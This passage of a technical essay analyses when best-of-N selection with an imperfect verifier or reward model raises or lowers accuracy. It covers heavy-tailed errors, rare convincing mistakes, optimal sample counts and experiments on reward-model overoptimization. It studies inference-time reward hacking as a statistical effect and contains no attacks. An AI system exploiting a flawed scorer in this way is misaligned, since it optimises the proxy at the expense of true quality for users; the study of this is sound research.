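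Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. They show how much depends on it with a small example. True quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the score equals the quality exactly, except for outputs of middling quality, between −1 and 1. Those get an extra normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and no tail is heavy, yet almost all the highest scores go to middling outputs because nothing else has any error. Average quality therefore stays bounded as the threshold rises. (The paper gives its limit as 0. The limit is actually 1, because the better of the middling outputs still have a head start over the rest, but the objection stands.)

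Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They had Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, score 16,000 short responses written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. The evidence from 30,000 sequences of random tokens was less clear, though still consistent with light tails. They take these results as a sign, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too. Earlier experimenters had nevertheless found that optimising against a reward model eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because error and quality depend on each other.

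The example with unequal spreads supports that explanation. Its scores are a mixture of two normal distributions, so they would pass any test for light tails, but accuracy still goes to zero. Testing the tail of all the scores together can't show whether best-of-N accuracy will decline, because the test doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also model the score as the sum of quality and independent error. They study the correlation between score and quality within the top fraction of items by score. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when this correlation goes to zero, which makes further selection useless, and *strong* when it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful.

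In the simplest case, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Above a certain score, the correlation between score and quality is exactly zero, and average quality stays constant. It levels off at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, but at only 0.58 if the average error is 1, compared with 0.5 for no selection. The right-or-wrong model has the same plateau.

When quality and error are both normal, the correlation also goes to zero, though extremely slowly, while average quality keeps rising. The correlation shrinks because the selected items' scores vary less and less, so the remaining error obscures more of the differences between them. A falling correlation at the top is therefore not evidence of falling accuracy.

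When quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong Goodhart. Average quality rises, drops sharply, and ends at the value it would have with no selection, so the harm is a loss compared with the peak. This agrees with the first threshold theorem of Kwa and colleagues, and with the fall back to p. If quality also follows a power law, the correlation tends to 1 when the error has the thinner tail and turns negative when the error has the thicker tail.

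El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a strict rule of thumb from the power-law case. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.9 over all items, a user shouldn't be more selective than the top 49%, and safely picking the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is far too pessimistic as general advice for best-of-N. It doesn't apply to normally distributed errors, where selection keeps helping. Even in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where quality and error both follow power laws, the strong effect appears only at about the top one in four million.

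Reported numerical calculations for lognormal errors show quality rising, falling and then rising again to a new high, though they come with a warning that the numbers may be unreliable. The subexponential theorem applies to lognormal errors and implies that quality eventually returns to its unselected average, so the second rise is either temporary or an artefact of the computation.

Their last theorem drops the assumption that error is independent of quality. They construct an error that has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, but a thicker tail where quality is worse. As selection becomes stricter, the highest scores belong to worse and worse items, and the average quality of the selected items falls without limit. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the worst possible result is an accuracy of zero, which the unequal spreads produce with much less extreme distributions.

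A more recent result seems to point the other way. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that best-of-N does not suffer severe catastrophic Goodhart under a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards called *sub-Weibull*. In this class, the chance of a reward larger than t shrinks at least as fast as an exponential of −t^θ, up to constants, for some positive θ. Values of θ below 1 allow tails heavier than exponential, but the class excludes power laws. For these rewards, the average reward of the best of N samples exceeds that of a single sample by at most order (log N)^(1/θ).

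This bound limits how inflated the winner's proxy reward, the score itself, can become, but not how often the winner is wrong. For independent errors with θ = 1/2, a case that both papers cover, the winning score grows like the square of log N, so going from a thousand samples to a million multiplies the leading term by only four. Meanwhile, the winner's true quality returns to the average of all samples, by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. The two results don't conflict, because one concerns the score and the other concerns true quality. Similarly, the inflation of a score between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1, yet accuracy can fall to zero.

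### The optimizer's curse

As the ten-answer example showed, the winning score can be too high even when selection works well. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this problem for people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In one of its examples, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error that averages zero. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. With ten options, the average excess is 1.54 standard deviations.

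Ben-Haim presents the general proof. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, whatever the errors are. If the estimates are unbiased, the truly best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more.

This argument doesn't imply that the choice gets worse. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with different, equally spaced true values, and later corrected an error in that simulation. Their correction (2007) reports that when neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen estimate is 0.54 too high on average (the original paper had 0.22), but the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. With a spacing of two standard deviations,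 the estimate is still 0.21 too high on average, and the choice is correct 92% of the time.

Best-of-N with normal errors of equal spread behaves the same way. In the first column of the table above, going from 10 samples to 100 raises the average overestimate of the winner's quality from about 1.4 to about 2.3 and accuracy from 64% to 84%.

The AI alignment literature uses the closely related term *regressional Goodhart*. Choosing by a noisy score selects for lucky errors as well as quality, so the winner's quality falls short of its score. If quality and error are both normal with mean zero, an item with score u has an average quality of u multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. With equal variances, each extra point of score raises average quality by half a point. Average quality still rises with score, so regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't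 by itself explain a decline. Kwa and colleagues' theorem for light-tailed errors generalises a consequence of this relationship.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge to get the expected true value given the estimate, then choosing the option with the highest expected value. For right and wrong answers, this means replacing each score with the local precision at that score. This removes the curse, because the winner's number is then an accurate probability of being right. But if local precision rises steadily with the score, the replacement doesn't change the order, and best-of-N submits the same answers as before.

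If local precision falls at high scores, replacing each score with the answer's probability of being right changes the order. In the example with power-law errors, an answer that scores 20 has a 34% chance of being right and one that scores 2.3 has a 57% chance, so the second should now rank above the first. Accuracy can no longer decline as more samples are drawn, because the new scores put the bands in the correct order. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. For best-of-N, that takes labelled answers from the rarest bands, as merging bands does.

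## Rare convincing errors and the sample count where accuracy peaks

Accuracy can also collapse because of one particular mistake, without a smooth tail of errors. Suppose that on some question, each sample has probability e (not the base of natural logarithms) of being a certain wrong solution, and the verifier scores that solution above everything else the generator writes. Best-of-N then submits the wrong solution whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − e)^N.

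If e is 0.001, the chance that the mistake appears is 1% with ten samples, 9.5% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. On average, it takes 1/e draws for the mistake to first appear, which is 1,000 here.

When the mistake doesn't appear, the samples look exactly like the output of a generator that never makes it. So

accuracy with N samples = (1 − e)^N × accuracy of the same system without the mistake

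Even if the second factor rises to 100%, accuracy can't exceed the first, which is about 99% at N = 0.01/e, 37% at N = 1/e and 5% at N = 3/e. Accuracy therefore falls sharply around N = 1/e, however good the verifier is on every other answer.

The highest accuracy best-of-N can reach before then depends on how common right answers are compared with the convincing mistake. Suppose this mistake is the only wrong answer that the verifier ranks above right answers. Accuracy is then (1 − e)^N − (1 − e − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single sample is right. If p and e are both small, the highest accuracy at any N depends almost entirely on their ratio. It is about 95% when right answers are a hundred times as common as the mistake, 72% when they are ten times as common, and 25% when the two are equally common. So on a question that the generator rarely gets right, even a very rare convincing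 mistake can greatly lower the highest accuracy.

### How a good average hides the mistake

An error like this barely changes the results of experiments with small N. *Whether or Where?* proves more generally that if two verifiers have the same local precision except in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-N accuracies differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is at most Nδ. With δ = 0.001 and ten samples, the difference is at most one percentage point.

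Average error is no better as a warning. Suppose a verifier is meant to score right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and does so perfectly except that it gives the convincing mistake a 1 (and the mistake wins any tie). Its average squared error is only e, or 0.001, but at N = 1,000 it submits a wrong answer at least 63% of the time. A second verifier that is off by about 0.03 on every answer has the same average squared error, but it never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, so drawing more samples can only raise its accuracy.

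Ruling out the mistake by inspection takes many samples. A wrong answer that appears with a top score with probability 3/n per sample has about a 5% chance of never appearing in n samples of a question. If none appears, being 95% confident that such errors lower accuracy by less than five percentage points at N samples requires 3N/n to be below 0.05, so n has to be at least 60N. For best-of-100, that means 6,000 samples of the same question. Labelling takes less work than sampling, since only the highest-scored answers need checking.

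### A bound that grows with N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much damage a verifier with a given average error can do. They measure the verifier by ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over the generator's own samples. They then compare best-of-N with some better way of answering the same question, which they call the comparator. With rewards between 0 and 1, and once N is large enough, the shortfall in average true reward is at most a constant times

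C × log(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

The coefficient C measures how much more often the comparator gives its answers than the generator does. If the comparator is always right and gives each correct answer in the same proportion as the generator does, C is 1/p, where p is the probability that the generator is right. A generator that is right one time in ten then has C = 10.

The first term covers the risk that no sample is as good as the comparator's answers, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term covers the verifier's errors. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N, so the average squared error among submitted answers is at most N × ε². Since an average error can't exceed the square root of the average squared error, a submitted answer's score overstates its true reward by at most √(N × ε²) on average.

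In the example with one convincing mistake, ε² equals e. The second term therefore reaches 1, the largest possible shortfall, at N = 1/e, the same sample count at which accuracy collapses according to the waiting-time argument. At smaller N, the bound allows a much larger shortfall than the example produces. With e = 0.001 and ten samples, it allows a shortfall of ten percentage points (ignoring constants), while the mistake causes a shortfall of only one.

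Despite this gap, the theorem's bound is tight in the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that for any N there is some problem where the shortfall is of order √(N × ε²), up to logarithmic factors. They build it from improbable responses that show up only when N is fairly large. The most harmful response for a given N is just common enough to appear among the N samples, and the verifier overrates it only moderately.

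For instance, suppose ordinary answers have a true reward of 0.5 and the verifier scores them correctly. With probability 3/N, the generator writes an answer that is worse by some amount D but gets a slightly higher score. Such an answer appears in about 95% of runs of N samples. It adds about 3D²/N to the average squared error, so if that error can be at most ε², D can be as large as ε√(N/3). At that value of D, the average loss from choosing the top-scored answer is about 0.55ε√N.

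However, the worst-case problem is different for each N. For a fixed question and mistake, the loss grows roughly in proportion to N at first and then levels off, as 1 − (1 − e)^N does. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the shortfall, so the actual shortfall may be smaller. In Huang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini as the generator, best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than a single answer when one reward model picked the answer, and 13.1% more accurate when another did.

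A tighter bound is available for answers that are simply right or wrong. To rank a wrong answer above a right one, the verifier has to be off by at least 0.5 on one of the two. Answers with errors that large make up at most 4ε² of all samples, since each contributes at least 0.25 to the average squared error. If none of them is among the N samples, the winner is right whenever any sample is right. So

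chance of a wrong winner ≤ (1 − p)^N + 4Nε²

With ε² = 0.00001 and 100 samples, the second term is 0.4%, compared with 3.2% for √(N × ε²). Moderate overrating, which causes the worst case for graded rewards, can't rank a wrong answer above a right one.

The best choice of N also differs between the two kinds of reward. For the general bound, Huang and colleagues recommend N of order (C × log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3). Ignoring the logarithm, cutting ε² by a factor of 1,000 would raise this N tenfold. They prove a second bound under a stronger condition, which limits how much more often the comparator may give any single answer than the model being sampled. Its first term shrinks exponentially with N, so the recommended N grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Right-or-wrong questions satisfy the stronger condition with the same C = 1/p, so Huang and colleagues expect best-of-N to do nearly as well as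 possible on them if N is well chosen.

### Where accuracy peaks with three bands

The exact formula for the gain from one more sample shows where this logarithm comes from. Take three bands of scores, of which the middle one is the most precise. With w again for a band's local precision and q for the chance that a sample scores in that band or lower, the gain is

(w2 − w1)(1 − q1) × q1^N − (w2 − w3)(1 − q2) × q2^N

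Since q1 is smaller than q2, the benefit of leaving the bottom band shrinks faster than the cost of reaching the top one. They are equal when

N* = ln[ (w2 − w1)(1 − q1) / ((w2 − w3)(1 − q2)) ] / ln(q2/q1)

Another sample improves accuracy as long as N is below N*, so the best number of samples is N* rounded up. If N* is itself a whole number, N* and N* + 1 samples are equally accurate. If N* is below 1, accuracy falls from the start. In the earlier three-band example, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.25/0.0006, or about 417, and q2/q1 is 1.998. This gives N* = 6.03/0.692 = 8.7, so the best number of samples is nine, which matches the table for that example.

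The top band's probability, 1 − q2, corresponds to e. It affects the peak mainly through the logarithm, but it almost entirely determines the sample count at which accuracy collapses. In the next table, the bottom half of the scores has a precision of 0.10 and the middle band has a precision of 0.60, while the probability of the always-wrong top band varies.

| Probability of the top band | Best N | Accuracy there | Accuracy back down to 30% at about |
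|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 55.7% | 69 samples |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 59.4% | 693 samples |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 59.9% | 6,931 samples |
| 1 in a million | 19 | 60.0% | 693,147 samples |

If the error is ten times rarer, accuracy takes ten times as many samples to collapse but peaks only three or four samples later. Each extra draw halves the remaining benefit of escaping the bottom band, so after three or four more draws that benefit is about ten times smaller, matching the tenfold reduction in harm from the error.

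Between the peak and the collapse, accuracy declines very slowly. With a one-in-a-million error, accuracy is still 59% at about 16,800 samples, almost 900 times the best N. Going from 19 samples to 100 lowers accuracy by about 0.005 percentage points, which no realistic experiment could detect. Someone who measures this curve would see a flat line and might reasonably conclude that more samples are harmless. The exact position of the peak matters very little here, and knowing it barely helps predict where the flat stretch ends.

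The fraction of top-band answers that are right also has little effect on the N at which accuracy peaks. If half of the top-band answers in the one-in-a-thousand case were right instead of none, the best N would move only from nine to twelve, but the long-run accuracy would rise from zero to 50%.

The logarithmic rule depends on good answers being common enough to find in a few draws. If the middle band starts at the 99th percentile instead of the 50th, with the top band still at one in 1,000, the best N is 235. If both bands are ten times rarer, the best N is 2,355. In that case, finding a good answer takes nearly as many draws as hitting a convincing mistake, and the best N grows in proportion to 1/e.

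All these peaks are in accuracy itself, unlike the peaks that appear when wrong answers carry a cost, which a later section covers.

### The condition for a peak with any score curve

Real scores seldom fall into three neat bands. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a condition for the peak that works for any relationship between score and true reward. They replace each score with its percentile u, the share of the generator's samples that score lower, written as a number between 0 and 1. The percentile of the best of n samples has density n × u^(n−1). If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, which for right-or-wrong answers is the local precision, then

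average true reward with n samples = ∫ r(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Khalaf and colleagues treat n as a continuous quantity and look for the point where the slope of this curve is zero. Differentiating gives

∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, over the same range

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones, and for n = 9 it changes sign at about the 89th percentile. Raising n slightly therefore removes weight from the percentiles below that point and adds it to roughly the top tenth. At a peak, the effects of these two changes on reward cancel out.

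For the three-band example, the solution is n = 9.2, while the formula for N* gave 8.7. They differ because the continuous curve is flat at 9.2, whereas N* is the point where adding one more sample would make no difference. The flat point must lie between N* and N* + 1, and in this example both values lead to nine samples.

Khalaf and colleagues also provide a smooth example with an exact solution. The true reward at percentile u is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), so it rises up to the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. The top-scored of n samples has an average reward proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which is largest at n = √156, or about 12.5. Twelve and thirteen samples give the same result. On a scale where the best answer has a reward of 1, the average is 0.19 for a single sample, 0.68 at the peak and 0.27 at 100 samples. The best n is close to 13 because one sample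 in 13 lies above the turning point. The peak isn't logarithmic here because the reward keeps improving up to that point.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves the condition numerically from a set of samples that have both scores and true rewards. The condition is standard calculus and holds at any interior peak of the curve. But the slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip, so a solution identifies the best n only if the curve has a single turning point and that point is a peak. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem to guarantee a single turning point.

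### Can accuracy turn more than once?

The theorem states that for any bounded true reward, the average reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. If that were right, a practitioner who saw accuracy begin to fall could be sure that it would never recover. Four bands of scores are enough to show that it's wrong. Let the bands end at the 50th, 95th, 99.9th and 100th percentiles, with precisions of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. The exact formula gives these results:

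| Samples | Winner from first band | Second band | Third band | Top band | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 74.3% | 22.1% | 0.5% | 49.7% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 7.7% | 87.4% | 4.9% | 26.5% |
| 5,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 89.5% |

Accuracy rises until five samples, falls to 25.8% at 67 samples, and then rises toward 90%, so it has two turning points. From 553 samples on, it is higher than at five. The jumps between bands don't cause this pattern, because replacing them with steep enough slopes would change the accuracies by an arbitrarily small amount. This counterexample doesn't come from a published paper, but readers can check it by hand with the band formula.

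The flaw in the proof is its use of a theorem by Samuel Karlin. Khalaf and colleagues write the slope of the average reward as the average of a function h over the winner's percentile, where h(u) = r(u) × (1/n + ln u). For each n, this function changes sign once, from negative to positive. Karlin's theorem implies that if a *fixed* function changes sign once, its average over the winner's percentile changes sign at most once as n grows. But h contains n, and the percentile where it changes sign moves upward as n grows, so the theorem doesn't apply.

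Karlin's theorem also preserves the order of the signs, which is another reason the step can't be valid. If the theorem applied here, the slope could only go from negative to positive, so the average reward could never rise and then fall, which is the pattern the paper sets out to explain.

The sound result is the earlier limit, that accuracy switches between rising and falling at most as often as local precision does. *Whether or Where?* proves this from the gain formula, in which N acts on the changes in local precision. Because those changes are the same for every N, a theorem about fixed functions applies.

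The four bands show how the proof works. The gain from one more sample is

0.25 × 0.5^N − 0.02 × 0.95^N + 0.0007 × 0.999^N

The three terms of the gain have signs plus, minus, plus. Dividing the gain by c^N, for some c between 0.95 and 0.999, doesn't move its zeros. Differentiating the result with respect to N multiplies each term by log(base/c), which is negative for the first two terms and positive for the last, so the signs become minus, plus, plus. Repeating both steps with c between 0.5 and 0.95 makes all three terms positive, so their sum is never zero. By Rolle's theorem, a function has at most one more zero than its derivative, so each differentiation removes at most one zero. The gain therefore has at most two zeros, and accuracy has at most two turning points. In this example it has two.

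When local precision rises and then falls, Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion does hold and their method does find the best n. *Whether or Where?* adds a simple stopping rule for this case, which is to stop at the first N where another sample doesn't help. On the four bands, this rule stops at five samples, with 50% accuracy, although 5,000 samples would reach 90%. HedgeTune would have two solutions, one near the peak at five samples and one near the trough at 67, and a root-finding method could return either.

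A related result in the same paper fails for the same reason. Khalaf and colleagues sort curves into four types by whether the true reward rises or falls at the very bottom and the very top of the score range. They predict steady improvement if it rises at both ends. Tilting each of the four bands very slightly upward would meet that condition, but accuracy would still drop by almost half between five and 67 samples because the condition doesn't rule out dips between the two ends.

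### Reading a measured peak

*Whether or Where?* points out that average accuracy over many questions can change direction more than once as more samples are drawn, even when accuracy on each single question does not. This can happen on a benchmark with only two questions. On the first, samples scoring in the bottom half are right 10% of the time, those in the top 5% are always wrong, and the rest are right 60% of the time, so accuracy rises to one peak and then falls. On the second, a single sample is right once in 1,000 tries and the verifier is perfect, so accuracy only rises. Average accuracy goes from 16% with one sample to 23% with four, then down to 5% with 50 and up to 50% with 5,000.

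This makes real curves hard to interpret. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose among them with OASST, a small open reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7%. They attribute the decline to atypical answers that lie outside the reward model's training data and that best-of-N selects more often as N grows.

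Rare mistakes could produce a decline about as large as the one on GSM8K. If each question had one convincing mistake with the same probability, that probability would have to be about one in 5,000 per sample for accuracy to drop from 79.3% to 71.5% at 512 samples. But average accuracy at 512 samples would be the same if one in ten of the questions answered correctly at the peak had a much more common convincing mistake and were already being answered wrongly, while the others had none. With more samples, accuracy would fall to half its peak by about 3,400 samples in the first case but stay near 71.5% in the second. Plotting accuracy separately for each question could distinguish the two cases well before 3,400 samples.

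Yu and colleagues tested their explanation by penalising atypical answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the same generator. They used its prediction error to measure how unusual a new answer was. With this penalty subtracted from the score, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 samples.

That fits the idea that the harmful answers are rare, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. When Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer, accuracy was 80.3% at 512 samples. Typical answers to these questions are evidently more likely to be right, so the penalty would help even if the reward model's mistakes were common. A more direct test would count how often the generator produces each of the wrong answers that are selected at 512 samples. If rare convincing errors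 cause the decline, most of those answers should appear only once or twice among several hundred samples.

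## Experiments with known true quality

When accuracy falls with a real verifier, as in the GSM8K decline that Yu and colleagues measured, several kinds of error may contribute. Experimenters can separate them by defining the true quality themselves, so they know exactly where the score is wrong. They have tested purely random errors, errors added at the top of the score range, and errors that small reward models learn in training.

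### Verdicts flipped at random

The simplest way to make a perfect verifier imperfect is to reverse some of its verdicts at random. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, did this with 512 GSM8K questions. A small language model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, answered each question 32 times, and 20.9% of its 16,384 responses were correct. A grading program compared each final answer with the reference answer. Hou then reversed each verdict with a fixed probability and used the altered verdicts to choose one of the 32 responses to each question.

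The last column of the table gives the measured accuracies. The other columns are calculated for a single question on which each sample is right 20% of the time.

| Verdicts flipped | 1 sample | 4 samples | 32 samples | Hou, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% | 99.9% | 77.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 49% | 69% | 53.1% |
| 30% | 20% | 33% | 37% | 28.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 21.1% |

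Random flips do a lot of damage, but accuracy never falls as the number of samples grows. To see why, let f be the chance of a flip. A right answer passes with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability f, so among the accepted answers

odds of being right = p/(1 − p) × (1 − f)/f

Passing the check multiplies the odds by 9 when 10% of verdicts flip, by 2.3 at 30%, and by 1 at 50%. Whenever f is below one half, accepted answers are therefore more likely to be right than rejected ones, so accuracy rises with every draw until it levels off at the verifier's precision. A wrong answer that slips through only ties with the right ones and doesn't outrank them. (If more than half the verdicts flipped, the accepted answers would be the worse ones and accuracy would fall from the start.)

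The measured accuracies are lower than the calculated ones mostly because real questions differ in difficulty. On 23% of the questions, all 32 responses were wrong, so no verifier could have selected a correct one. When 10% of the verifier's verdicts are flipped, drawing more samples would add little. Each response then has at least a 10% chance of passing on any question, so the chance that all 32 fail is at most 3.4%, and the measured accuracy of 53.1% should be within a few points of the highest that more samples could give.

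Hou explains the loss differently, arguing that selection picks a maximum among closely ranked candidates and becomes more sensitive to flips as the number of samples grows. This explanation doesn't fit pass/fail verdicts very well, because the chance of submitting a wrong answer falls as more samples are drawn. The gap to a perfect verifier does grow, from 10 percentage points at four samples to 31 at 32 on the example question.

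Hou computed each flip from the text of the response, so a response that appeared twice would get the same verdict both times. Worked solutions of about 100 tokens probably rarely repeat word for word, so the flips are almost independent. If the flip were instead fixed for each *final answer*, a single flip could mark as correct every response that gives the generator's most common wrong answer.

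Hou also tried a verifier that checked only the format of a response. With this verifier, best-of-32 was right 21.3% of the time, about the same as a single draw. With the same prompt on a separate set of questions, 94% of the model's responses had the required format, so the check rules out very little. A majority vote, which needs no verifier, was right 45.5% of the time.

### Independent errors of a chosen shape

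With continuous scores, a scoring error can rank a bad answer above a good one. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with a score equal to true quality plus an independent error, using 100 trials and N from 1 to 65,536. They drew quality from either a normal distribution or a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. They drew the error from a normal distribution, t-distributions with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, a lognormal distribution or a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean.

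They scaled quality to a standard deviation of 2 and the error to 1, except for the Lévy distribution, which has no finite standard deviation. Apart from the Lévy cases, the scores have a correlation of 0.89 with true quality, which is good by ordinary standards.

With normal errors, the winner's quality kept rising up to 65,536 samples, the largest N. When quality is normal too, a winner's average quality is 80% of its score, or about 7.7 at that N, nearly four standard deviations above the average sample. In five of the six combinations of lognormal or t-distributed errors with the two kinds of quality, the winner's quality rose at first and began to decline at around 100 or 1,000 samples. With Lévy errors, it never rose significantly above its starting level. This is unsurprising, since a standard Lévy variable exceeds 100 about 8% of the time, and an error of 100 far outweighs any difference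 in quality.

The position of the peaks depends on how the tails of the quality and error distributions compare. When quality is normal and errors are t-distributed with 3 degrees of freedom, about 140 samples in 100,000 have a quality above 6, and about 100 have an error above 6. At a level of 8, the order is reversed, with 3 samples in 100,000 for quality and 41 for error. Once N is large enough for the winner to come from this region, its score is more likely to reflect a large error than high quality.

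In the sixth combination, where quality has 10 degrees of freedom and the error has 5, the tails don't cross until about 15, which quality and error each exceed in only three or four samples per million. Kwa and colleagues say that quality peaks at around 100,000 samples and then declines. The tail calculation makes a peak of that order plausible, but 100,000 is more than the largest N in the design they describe.

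They present the simulation as consistent with their threshold theorems, and it mostly is, but the theorems don't cover one of the five early declines. In that case quality follows a t-distribution and the errors are lognormal. The theorem for heavy-tailed errors requires quality to have the lighter tail, but a t-distribution has a power-law tail, which is heavier than any lognormal's. The top-scored sample's quality must therefore eventually recover and grow without limit. With a standard lognormal rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the tails cross back at a level that only about one sample in 10^63 reaches, so nobody will ever see the recovery. I take this as a warning about limit theorems in general, because the limit here is the opposite of what happens at any usable N.

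The simulation isolates the effect of the error distribution's shape, since nothing else changes between runs. It can't show how a real verifier's errors are distributed, or whether they are independent of quality.

### A score reversed only at the top

Khalaf and colleagues planted an error that depends entirely on quality. They had a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, write 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and treated a reward model's scores as the summaries' true quality. The proxy score was identical to the true score except among the top summaries, where they reversed the order, so the best summary got the lowest score in that group and the worst got the highest. They reversed the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% and drew up to 1,000 samples.

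True reward rose and then fell, as it had to. The outcome in terms of rank follows from the distribution of the winner's percentile. Let c be the percentile where the reversed slice begins. A winner at score percentile u has a true percentile of u if u is below c, and 1 + c − u if it is above. Averaging over the winner's percentile gives

average true percentile with n samples = (1 + c)(1 − c^n) − n/(n + 1) × (1 − 2c^(n+1))

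With the top 5% reversed, the winner's quality peaks at 52 samples, where the winner is on average better than 96.3% of the generator's summaries, and then falls toward 95%. This peak agrees with a figure that Khalaf and colleagues report. With the top 20% reversed, the winner's quality peaks at 85.5% with 12 samples and falls toward 80%. In the 5% case, a softer selection rule, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, has a 10% higher expected reward than best-of-n from about 50 samples.

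So even when a verifier is perfect on 95% of all answers, the winner's true quality can peak at around 50 samples. It then falls by only about one percentile point, because even the worst answer in the reversed slice is better than 95% of the others. How large the drop looks depends on the scale, and Khalaf and colleagues measure reward in this experiment as the chance that the winner's true reward beats a random summary's by at least 10%. A planted slice of wrong answers, like the top band in the three-band example, would have been far more harmful at the same size.

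When the reversed slice is a small share of samples, the peak comes at about 2.7 divided by that share. A reversed slice of one in 1,000 would therefore put the peak near 2,700 samples, well past the end of their experiment. They had to make the flaw fairly common to see its effect within 1,000 draws, so the experiment doesn't show how common such flaws are in practice.

### A large reward model in place of the truth

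In the best-known experiment of this kind, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describes how they used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the generator, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The proxies' errors therefore arose from training and were not planted. Best-of-n then selected responses by proxy score, and the gold model scored the winners. Using a model instead of human judges made it practical to measure true quality at very large n.

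They described the amount of selection by the KL divergence between best-of-n's output and the generator's. This depends only on n. Averaging the logarithm of the winner's percentile density, n × u^(n−1), over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. With d defined as the square root of this divergence, they found that the average gold reward, measured from that of a single sample, follows

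R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy model. Gao and colleagues chose this form by trying several on data up to n = 1,000, and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, where the prediction held up. That makes it a good deal more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). (The position of the peak is α/(2β), although a caption in the paper gives this as the maximum gold score.) Gold reward returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence at the peak.

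The fitted α and β determine the sample count at which gold reward peaks. If α is 4.86 times β, for example, the peak is at d = 2.43, where the divergence is 5.9, and solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 5.9 gives n of about 1,000. This count is very sensitive to the ratio α/β. Raising the ratio by 10% moves the peak to about 3,400 samples, and lowering it by 10% moves the peak to about 320. The error matters little, though, because the gain in gold reward is within 1% of its maximum anywhere between those two counts.

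The formula also predicts how long the gain lasts after the peak:

| Peak at | Half the gain lost at | All of the gain lost at |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples | 161 | 742 |
| 100 samples | about 100,000 | about 5 million |
| 1,000 samples | about 80 million | about 50 billion |

These numbers surprised me, given the paper's reputation as the standard demonstration that best-of-n can backfire. A proxy bad enough to peak at ten samples loses its whole gain within a thousand, but one that peaks at 1,000 would lose almost nothing at any practical sample count. Most of the table also lies outside the tested range, and the formula can't hold at every sample count, because it sends gold reward to minus infinity, which is impossible with a finite number of score bands.

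The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and larger proxies had a smaller β, meaning a gentler decline. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and so at almost the same number of samples.

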